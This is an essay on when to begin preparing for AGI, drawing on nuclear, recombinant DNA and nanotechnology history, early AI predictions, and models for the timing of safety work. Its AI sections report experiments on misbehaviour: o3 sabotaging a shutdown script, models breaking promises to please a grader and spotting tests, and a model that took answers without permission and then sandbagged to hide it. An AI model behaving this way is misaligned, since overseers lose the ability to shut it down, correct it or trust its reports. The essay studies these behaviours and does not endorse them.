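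In "Prosaic AI alignment", a 2016 blog post, Christiano suggested that safety researchers concentrate on the possibility that developers will build AGI with roughly the methods they already have, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Researchers could then experiment on existing systems instead of debating hypothetical ones. The following year, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, which has a very different architecture, so research on one design can be useful for another.

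Such research may still not finish in time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want) was in much better shape. The assumption he chose in 2016 has held up so far, but ten years of work based on it have not produced a solution that satisfies him.

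LeCun's proposed architecture is also detailed enough to study. His LeCun (2024) lecture slides call for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", a phrase he repeated in a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. Among the actions it tried out in its world model, the system would choose the one that minimises

(distance from its goal) + (penalties for breaking safety rules).

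We can already see one way this could fail. LeCun's world models leave unimportant details out of their summaries. If a household robot's summary of a room left out a toy on the stairs, no penalty for dangerous clutter, however large, would affect its plans. The builders would have to make sure the summaries included everything the safety rules refer to. LeCun asks for safety by design in a machine that nobody has finished building, so in practice he doesn't seem to think all safety work has to wait for it.

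These studies may be irrelevant, because their assumptions may never come true. Suppose we give a 60 per cent chance to AGI built with known methods, 20 per cent to AGI that learns like a brain and 20 per cent to something else. Studies of the first two would then cover 80 per cent of the probability. The remaining 20 per cent would include any discovery that nobody has thought of. Conditional research helps least with such a discovery, because nobody can study an unknown design by assuming it. Researchers have to rely instead on questions that don't depend on the design, such as how cheap labour affects wages. *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't fill this gap, because it treats AI as a technology that spreads gradually. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), written for AI as Normal Technology by one of its two authors, says that this view holds unless there is a discontinuity.

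Nordmann would add that attending to these possibilities distracts from present problems. In a 2008 paper, "Ethics, Speculation, and Values", Rebecca Roache replied that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, society would be unprepared for the ones that came true. She also thought that debating possible futures helps people work out what they value. That seems right for Byrnes's question about which future people would prefer, since their answer could affect what they choose to build. But it isn't a reply to Nordmann's complaint that people forget the "if".

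Forecasters can estimate separately how likely a scenario is and what would happen in it. Ezra Karger and colleagues did this in a March 2026 study of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, defining the scenarios by what AI could do, not how it worked. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even for rapid progress, only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4 per cent a year. The experts' median forecast across all scenarios was 2.5 per cent, according to Swedroe's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

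An invented example shows how the two kinds of forecast fit together. If slow and moderate progress each have a 40 per cent chance and rapid progress has 20 per cent, and growth in the three cases would be 2.0, 2.2 and 3.5 per cent, then expected growth is

0.4 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 2.2 + 0.2 × 3.5 ≈ 2.4 per cent.

Somebody who read only about rapid progress would remember 3.5 per cent and make the mistake Nordmann described. But a finance ministry that planned only for 2.4 per cent would be unprepared for the one case in five in which the economy changed fastest.

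## How has early study of future technologies turned out?

People have tried to prepare for technologies that were very new or did not exist yet, and some of those attempts are old enough to judge. In 2015, Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, studied two of them, the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to control nuclear weapons and a 1975 conference on genetic engineering. She wanted to know whether preparing for AI was unrealistically ambitious.

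### The nuclear chain reaction

Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark on 11 September 1933, in a talk to a scientific meeting in Leicester about a quarter of a century of work on changing one element into another. The journal *Nature*, in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), reported it as a warning to anyone hoping to get power this way. As the physics blog Backreaction (2011) explains, that was a reasonable thing to say about the method he was discussing, in which an accelerator fired protons at a target. Splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than one proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed. If one in 100 million hit, and each carried half a million electronvolts, the experimenters spent

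100 million × 0.5 million = 50 trillion electronvolts

to get 17 million back.

Szilard, a Hungarian who had recently fled to England from the Nazis, recalled that a way round this problem came to him the next day as he crossed a London street, though historians dispute the exact timing. Suppose some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Each reaction would then cause two more, and nobody would need an accelerator to keep the process going. After 81 rounds of doubling, the total number of reactions would be

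2^81 − 1 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24,

or roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, or whether any could. The historian Alex Wellerstein, writing on the blog Restricted Data, finds Szilard's 1934 patent confused. Most of it describes a chain in which carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth with the help of double neutrons, which nobody had observed. That chain would not grow. Szilard also suggested a beryllium reaction that would multiply neutrons, but it uses up energy instead of releasing it. He had mentioned uranium and thorium in an earlier draft but removed the passage. Wellerstein thinks physicists were right to ignore the patent at the time. A commenter objects that Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920, so they were a respectable guess. Even so, nobody could have built a reactor or a bomb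 from the patent.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard tried to control his idea for a chain reaction. He persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. Some suspected he wanted money. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study, it isn't clear whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the technology or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither.

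The element Szilard needed turned out to be uranium, which chemists in Berlin split in December 1938. When he urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

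By mid-March 1939, their experiments at Columbia had shown that uranium released about two neutrons each time it split, which made a chain reaction just possible. They agreed to delay publication, and prominent British physicists promised to support the plan. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published the discovery that splitting uranium released neutrons, and in April it refused to hold back its estimate of the number. The group doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and a mistaken press release had led it to think that Americans had already announced the result. The French estimate of between three and four neutrons was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it persuaded physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began research programmes.

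Szilard did better in 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. At Szilard's urging, a senior colleague asked Fermi to keep this secret. German physicists measured the same property wrongly and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen but never got enough of it. By that summer, a committee of American physicists was checking all fission papers before publication, without a government order. MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

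The famous letter to Roosevelt also achieved less than people often assume. It led to a committee on uranium, but the committee doesn't seem to be why the American programme later sped up. Byers, in *Fermi and Szilard*, dates the start of the bomb project to late 1941, after American physicists had seen a memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. These two refugees in Britain had worked out that enough of a rare type of uranium could be separated to make a bomb.

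This history gives some support to Hanson's view that study becomes much more productive once people know the mechanism. For five years Szilard could see what was at stake but could not tell his colleagues which results to keep quiet. Once he knew that the element was uranium, he could name particular measurements. His early thinking gave him a head start, though it is easy to exaggerate how much. Soon after hearing about fission, Fermi had calculated the size of the hole that a kilogram of uranium might make in Manhattan, so Szilard stood out in 1939 mainly because he was ready to act.

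The atomic bomb also needed more than one discovery. Weart lists nine made between 1934 and 1940, and says the list is incomplete. Joliot's group thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the only design they had considered, which would have used tons of natural uranium, but the bombs of 1945 used either a rare type of uranium or a new element, plutonium. Even so, less than seven years passed between the discovery that uranium could be split and the destruction of Hiroshima.

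### Recombinant DNA

In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but stopped after another scientist asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer. A year later, new methods made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974, a committee led by Berg called for a pause in some of these experiments, and every laboratory seems to have complied.

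The conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 ended the pause. Scientists there sorted experiments by risk, set stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones, and banned a few. The American government's medical research agency made the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. As evidence grew that the experiments were safe, regulators relaxed the rules.

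The dangers discussed at Asilomar turned out to be close to non-existent, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). One reason is that DNA often moves between species in nature, which nobody at the conference knew. The scientists may still have been right to act, because a small chance of a disastrous epidemic could justify a short pause. Grace found no strong evidence on whether they should have known better. The clearest benefit was a side effect of the new rules, which forced many researchers who had come from other subjects to learn to handle microbes safely.

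We can't tell how well the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Part of the plan was to use weakened bacteria that were meant to die outside a laboratory, but these were tougher than their designers believed. Grace also points out that the value of a partial precaution depends on the kind of harm. Suppose an organism escapes once a month on average and the rules halve that rate. The rules prevent half the harm if each escape gives people a stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster from an average of one month to two.

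The Asilomar meeting, often cited as a model for AI, is weak evidence about studying a technology whose design is unknown, because scientists could already do the experiments. The organisers spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and they deliberately left out biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people. Another meeting, fifty years later, returned to some of the questions they had not settled. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an account of part of that later meeting, says the thinking that came out of Asilomar equated containment with safety. That made sense for bacteria in a laboratory, but it is no help with genetically modified crops, which farmers plant in open fields.

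### Molecular nanotechnology

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler went much further ahead of the technology. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost anything by putting atoms in chosen places. An assembler could also build another assembler. If each one took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, ten hours would allow 36 doublings, and one machine would become

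2^36 ≈ 69 billion.

Drexler warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control and consume the living world, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. He and others founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. In 2000 the institute published safety guidelines against designing machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

Forty years after the book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that no set of molecular "fingers" could control atoms as precisely as an assembler would need to. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that living cells already build complex molecules with molecular machines. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems could eventually do. The "nanotechnology" now on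 the market consists mostly of fine particles and coatings, which carry the same risks as ordinary chemicals. Nordmann was responding to ethicists' interest in the more exotic kind when he complained about "if and then".

But the work wasn't all wasted. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need parts that could survive and multiply on their own, so its designers could rule out grey goo from the start. They reached this conclusion by analysing possible designs, without a machine to test. Their argument may prove useful if assemblers are ever built, but nobody faces the problem yet.

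Drexler's doubling calculation is correct, but it starts from a machine that may never exist. Arguments about self-improving AI have a similar form, and a correct formula for how progress would compound doesn't establish whether the process will start. The AI arguments have a stronger starting point, though, because machines already do a lot of intellectual work, while general assemblers still don't exist.

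### Claims about advanced AI before 2017

Some researchers also studied advanced AI early. I. J. Good (1966), a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He began his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by saying that human survival depended on building one early. The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century, based partly on estimates of the brain's computing power. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

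Two later works had more influence on research. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, focused on faults that researchers could already study in small learning systems. The table also includes a forecast by Yudkowsky.

| Claim | Source | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An ultraintelligent machine will probably exist by 2000 | Good | Wrong |
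| It will probably contain very large artificial neural networks | Good | Borne out by the leading systems so far |
| It will set off an "intelligence explosion" | Good | Undecided |
| Superhuman AI will exist by about 2033 | Bostrom, 1998 | Undecided |
| Even a chess robot will resist being turned off, unless its designers take care | Omohundro | Wrong for existing chess programs |
| Advanced systems of any design will try to protect themselves | Omohundro | Undecided, with some supporting evidence |
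| Almost all advanced systems will protect their measure of success from corruption | Omohundro | Undecided, with some evidence against |
| AI may behave well because people are testing it | Bostrom, 2014 | Borne out |
| An AI that has behaved well may turn on people once it is strong enough | Bostrom, 2014 | Undecided |
| Systems will exploit flaws in their reward | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Borne out |
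| People will be unable to check everything a system does | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Borne out |
| A small group is likelier than a large industry to build AGI | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Undecided |

Good got the date wrong, but his guess about neural networks was impressive given how little they could do in the 1960s. He also thought designers would first need to understand the brain or human thought better. Developers of language models have made a lot of progress without doing so, though they haven't yet built the machine he described.

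The chess robot is the clearest failure of reasoning about "any design". Omohundro (2008) predicted that without special precautions such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself. Chess programs now beat every human player, and they do none of these things. A chess program represents only the board, so it has no representation of an off switch. Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that models the world and its own place in it, and superhuman chess did not require such a system.

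Language-model agents come closer to what he had in mind. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before the end. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown program despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that this kind of resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems. They concluded that the model had been confused about its priorities and had no desire to survive.

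That explanation challenges Omohundro less than it seems to, because his argument, like the earlier one about off switches, requires only an unfinished task, and o3 had one. But he also wrote that the drives would appear "unless explicitly counteracted". If one clear sentence is enough to counteract them, they are much less alarming than the paper suggests.

### Systems that exploit their reward

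Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess in an office. It could earn the reward by cleaning the office or by closing its eyes. Developers of language models now face this problem all the time, because they train models with automatic graders, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader without learning to do what its developers wanted.

The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then put both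 copies in a situation where the model had promised its supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. They conveyed the grader's preference through training rather than in the instructions because the model might otherwise have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

They applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

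| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials. Without any invented documents, the late version broke its promise nearly 87 per cent of the time. So most of the difference came from it becoming honest when it thought honesty would score well. The honesty is good, but the reason for it is worrying. Similarly, in coding, late versions were more willing to adopt whatever style they thought the grader liked. Their deference to other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested an open model that someone had trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared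 with 33 for the ordinary version.

These models had no safety training and the situations were artificial, so the results don't measure how often a released model would break a promise. But a tendency that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 did grow during the training of a leading model. This is some evidence against Omohundro, who expected almost all advanced systems to protect their measure of success from corruption, as a person who cares about their health would want an accurate thermometer. A defender could answer that the grader's score was never the model's goal, so fooling the grader doesn't corrupt the model's own measure of success. We would have to know what the model's goal is to settle this.

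The same research supports Bostrom's warning about tests. Some models in these experiments noticed the conflict between user and grader, concluded that it was a trap, and sided with the user for that reason. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. This is evidence that models can hide what they have done, but not that one would seize power as soon as it could, which was Bostrom's larger fear.

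The people who predicted reward exploitation were right, but the problem remains unsolved ten years after their warning. The usual remedy is to train on more examples in which earning the reward and achieving the real aim require different actions. Højmark and colleagues expect this to work poorly, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will pass those examples too. It is also unclear how much the early warning helped, because developers would have run into the problem by themselves, just as Fermi recognised the danger of uranium soon after he heard about fission.

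Early warnings about AI may have unintentionally sped up its development. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind attract funding, and that his work had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly joking at Yudkowsky's expense, but such an effect has a precedent. Szilard wanted to keep nuclear weapons from the Nazis and ended up helping the United States build them.

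### The small group

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky thought AGI was more likely to come from a small group than from a large industry. Byrnes still finds this plausible, but writes that Christiano has cited it as a failed prediction. A commenter replied that Christiano had only listed it among Yudkowsky's relevant views, without claiming that events had settled the question. The same list included a bet about the Higgs boson, which Yudkowsky did get wrong.

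Yudkowsky's prediction looks worse than it did in 2008. The leading models come from companies with thousands of employees and enormous data centres. If one of these models becomes AGI through further scaling and engineering, the prediction will be wrong. But if language models stall and a handful of researchers find a different design that runs on ordinary hardware, as Byrnes expects, Yudkowsky will be right. Citing the success of large companies as proof that no idea is missing therefore assumes that those companies are on the right path.

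The prediction doesn't cover the intermediate possibility well. If a small group finds the missing idea and a large company builds the machine, both sides could claim to have been right. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, for example, but it took an industry to turn their idea into today's systems.

### How the sample misleads

These cases are a poor guide to how often early study succeeds, because nobody chose them at random. We remember Szilard because the bomb worked. Physicists and inventors have issued many other warnings about machines that came to nothing, and hardly anyone has written their histories. Suppose people make 1,000 early warnings and 5 per cent of them are right. If historians remember 80 per cent of the correct ones and 4 per cent of the others, the record will contain

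50 × 0.80 = 40 correct warnings and 950 × 0.04 = 38 mistaken ones.

Someone who read only the record would think that early warnings are right about half the time. Grace notes a milder version of this problem in the Asilomar case. Most of the actions she examined achieved their immediate aims, but she learned of them because people later considered them important.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for less famous cases. It examined 20 possible examples of people acting a decade or more before a complicated danger arrived, without much help from experience or other scientists. It scored them out of ten, giving the most weight to how early people acted and how little feedback they had. Szilard's efforts got 7.24 and Asilomar 5.7. None of the new cases scored higher than Szilard, though a few came close, including early work on antibiotic resistance and on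 codes that quantum computers could not break. One person spent about half an hour on each case, so the exact scores mean little. Still, a search that began with friends' suggestions and a cash reward might have been expected to find at least one clear example.

In nearly all the cases, people could learn from experience as they prepared. Planners for Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss army watched other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests that either such feedback is common and AI researchers will get it too, or AI is unusual in offering little of it. Experiments like those on o3 now provide a good deal of feedback about language models, but they would provide much less about a design that nobody has discovered.

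The record can also make early study look worse than it was, because when people prevent a disaster, the warning may look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded there had never been a problem. Asilomar probably isn't an example, since later research showed that the feared organisms were mostly harmless.

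Vague predictions bias the record in the other direction, because almost any outcome can confirm them. "Advanced AI will behave in ways its makers did not intend" would have come true in nearly every future, including one in which AI caused no serious harm. A prediction deserves credit only if it could easily have failed. Good's predicted date for an ultraintelligent machine met that standard and turned out wrong. The promise-breaking experiment also met it, because the two copies of o3 could have behaved alike. Several verdicts in the table are less certain. Bostrom wrote about so many ways AI might go wrong that some were likely to happen, and anyone who compares his book with the news in 2026 can choose which passages to count.

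## Should the work start now or wait for clearer signs?

The record is too biased to give a reliable success rate for early study, so planners have to compare the downsides of starting now with those of waiting. Whether to start now depends on how long the work takes, how much of it would still be useful once people knew the design, and how much warning planners would get.

### Reasons to wait

Hanson's main reason for waiting is *opportunity cost*, the value of what the same money and people could do instead. He told AI Impacts that people who save their resources will have more to spend later and know more about the problem. Money invested at 3 per cent a year above inflation doubles in about 23 years, so a foundation that waited from 2026 until 2049 could pay for twice as much research. Labour is harder to save. A researcher who ignores AGI this year can't do two years' work in one later,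 so waiting saves her time only if she does something else useful in the meantime.

Some researchers have modelled this choice for donors. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best policy is to spend nothing on research while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, then about 3 per cent of capital a year once the median forecast is a few decades away. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 per cent a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. The actual rate was at most 3 per cent. But in most cases their best schedule was only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending just the interest, so a donor who gets the timing somewhat wrong may lose less than the debate suggests.

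Hanson also thinks people should build a research field only shortly before they need it. He said this in 2019, when he expected AGI to take at least a century. By the same rule, if a field takes ten years to build, most people who accept the forecasts of late 2026 should already be building it.

He expects problems with AI to appear on a small scale before they become serious, so that people can fix them early. For now, he would rather people worked on deepfakes and computer security. He makes an exception for AGI that appears suddenly and fully formed, because people could influence it only beforehand and, not knowing the date, would have to start at once. He thinks this is unlikely, and his case for waiting depends on that judgement.

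Early warnings can also do harm if they sound like false alarms. Enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years, and Hanson worries that nobody will believe them when it becomes practical. He thinks AI has the same problem, because 100,000 fans drown out the 100 experts who might describe the risk carefully. An engineer loses credibility if she says a pipe will break soon and it holds, but not if she says only that it could break.

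Even an accurate warning can look like a false alarm. If somebody correctly gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years, there is an 80 per cent chance that it won't. Many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction, so Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject when 2027 passes and the scenario hasn't come true. Byrnes replies to Hanson in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* that in nearly everything he reads in favour of early work, the writers are careful to say that nobody knows the date. That may be true, but Hanson is worried about what the public hears.

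In the best-known comparison, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He added in a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" A year later he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, and that the hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of job losses.

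Mars would become overpopulated very slowly. If 1,000 settlers increased their numbers by 2 per cent a year, they would need about 465 years to reach 10 million, and they could watch the problem grow. Ng's comparison therefore assumes that people will also have long warning of AGI, which is the point in dispute. Settlers would have to solve other problems before they landed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that developing AGI without preparing for success is like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what we would breathe. Job losses, Ng's own example of a serious problem, are also a consequence of AI that economists can study without knowing the design.

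### Leaving the work to AI

A newer argument for waiting is that advanced AI will do most of the work better than we can. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought describe and reply to it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). According to the argument, if superintelligence has goals that conflict with ours, it will take over and no other preparation will matter, and if its goals match ours, it can solve the remaining problems for us. On this view, people should work on alignment now and leave everything else for later.

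MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the case for waiting for some kinds of work. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today will make a difference only until that happens. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, though they would like a few people to become experts in it. But some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. If the group then controlled the superintelligence too, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

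Other opportunities may close early. Countries are already setting rules for autonomous weapons that could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. Some delays would also remain however clever the AI was, because treaties take years to negotiate, elected leaders serve for years, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions.

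Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of building superintelligence first, and each values a share *x* of the world's resources at √*x*, so that the first part of the share matters most. If the winner takes everything, each country's expected value is 0.5. If they agree that the winner will keep 80 per cent and give the loser 20, it is

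0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67.

Both countries should therefore want the agreement before either wins. Once one has won, sharing would reduce the value it gets from 1 to 0.89, so it would no longer have a selfish reason to sign and would have one to break an earlier promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, but think AI might help.

AI companies also intend to hand much of the alignment work to AI, a plan Wiblin discussed with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. One difficulty is that people would be relying on an AI they don't yet trust to make itself safe. Another is that no company has promised to devote a particular share of its AI labour to safety at the critical time, when competition might be most intense.

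Still, people can prepare to delegate work to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends collecting useful data and writing well-defined questions now, so that AI can start on them as soon as it is able. Rules often prevent civil servants who handle sensitive material from using the best models, and governments could change those rules before an emergency. Leaving work to AI makes most sense when the work is mainly thinking, and less when it also requires trust, agreement or a change of leadership, which take time even after somebody has thought of the right answer.

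### Which work is better done early?

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes one effect that favours later work and four that favour earlier work. He calls the first *nearsightedness*, because people see a danger less clearly the further away it is. A researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe might discover that another danger was more important, that regulation would have helped more, or that AI companies would have solved the problem anyway. She might also find that new tools have made the same research easy. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

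*Course setting* means working out whether an effort is going in the right direction, and redirecting it if not. Suppose 100 researchers are going to spend ten years on the wrong problem. Discovering the mistake at the start can save 1,000 years of their labour, but discovering it after eight years can save only 200.

*Self-improvement* is a lasting increase in what a person or organisation can do. A student gets more use out of a degree earned at 22 than one earned at 60, and an organisation benefits for longer if it fixes its bad management early.

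*Growth* increases the labour or money available later. Ord suggests that an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of work in the long run. But a movement that grows by 15 per cent a year only doubles in five years and needs 33 years to become a hundred times larger, so recruiting loses much of its advantage if AGI is close. Ord also warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

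*Serial depth* matters when work has stages that must follow one another, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. If the stages need at least *S* years, and the rest of the work amounts to *W* person-years that *n* people can share, the project takes roughly

*S* + *W*/*n*

years. With *S* = 6 and *W* = 40, ten people need ten years. A hundred people still need 6.4 years, and even a million AI researchers couldn't finish in less than six unless they also shortened the stages. They might shorten a stage that consisted of reasoning, but not one that required watching how a system behaved over a year of ordinary use. Ord was least certain about this effect, because the business examples he knew suggested that people need to allow a couple of years at most.

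In 2014, Ord recommended more work on course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more specific research after that. He also allowed for some early research to find out whether the risk was real and to interest mainstream academics. The surveys he used gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, then 25 to 35 years away. That decade has now passed and his own median for transformative AI is 12 years away, so by his reasoning specific research should get more weight than it did in 2014.

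Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives another reason to start early, which is that later workers can't help if AGI arrives before they start. Suppose each extra unit of work is worth 1 divided by the total that people complete in time. If AGI comes soon, that total will be 10 units, and if it comes late, it will be 1,000. Even if early arrival has only a 5 per cent chance, a unit of work done now is worth

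0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005

because of the early case, and only 0.95 × 1/1,000 = 0.00095 because of the late one. Cotton-Barratt concludes that people may be investing too little in the possibility that AI comes soon, even though it is relatively unlikely. The result depends on early work being useful at all, so it doesn't overcome nearsightedness. If the early case involves an unknown design, ten units of work on the wrong design may be worth nothing.

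### How much warning would there be?

People who wait need a sign that tells them when to start. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no sign of AGI would be clear enough for everyone to agree on. He compared the situation to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of the people who were alone, 75 per cent reacted, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. A fire alarm helps because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected the evidence for AGI to be more like smoke, because whenever a machine did something impressive, people could decide that the task had needed less intelligence than they had thought.

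Inventors can be badly wrong about how close they are to succeeding. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky thinks such estimates often mean only that the speaker doesn't see how to make the invention work, which feels much the same two years beforehand as fifty. But Wright made the remark after a discouraging season with a glider that produced far less lift than the brothers had calculated, and people remember it because it turned out to be so wrong. This one case doesn't show how often experts miss an imminent breakthrough.

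Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered hesitantly. One said putting away clean dishes without breaking them, and the other said scoring high on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. If experts can't say what AI won't be able to do within two years, they have little basis for saying that AGI is at least fifty years away.

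Opinion since then has mostly followed the pattern Yudkowsky expected. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin had recorded a video about why many experts had moved their AGI forecasts later, but opinion was shifting back toward earlier dates before he could publish it.

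Even if not everyone agrees, people can choose a sign in advance and decide what they will do when it appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Somebody would have to define this carefully, because people could otherwise disagree about whether it was imminent or years away. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the short research tasks that people hand to them, but much of the researchers' work takes longer.

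Hanson has also suggested a tracking system that would tell people when to start. He would keep a core of perhaps ten to a hundred researchers who know enough to judge the signs. He has studied one possible source of data, a survey in which people rated about 800 kinds of American jobs on a five-point scale of automation. In 2019 he reported that 25 characteristics of a job predicted about half of the variation in these ratings, and that the pattern had hardly changed in 20 years. If AI began to automate a new kind of work, the pattern should change. Such a change could give good warning of a gradual transition, but it would be much less useful for a sudden discovery, because a laboratory could have the new system before it affected any of those jobs.

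A hardware overhang would make the warning even shorter, because the computers needed would already exist when the design was found. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 4 × 10^8 seconds. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second, which is a rough and disputed estimate, it has done about 4 × 10^23 operations in that time. A reader of Byrnes's arguments estimated in 2025 that a training run of about this size cost $200,000 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. In 90 days, 100,000 GPUs each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would do about 3 × 10^26 operations, enough for more than 700 such runs.

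If somebody found a design that learned as efficiently as a brain, many companies could train it without waiting for new hardware. Even if the estimate of $200,000 for a training run were a hundred times too low, the run would cost $20 million, which the large companies could easily afford. But the research may cost much more than the final training run. The discoverer might need thousands of experiments to find the design, which could give other people more time to notice.

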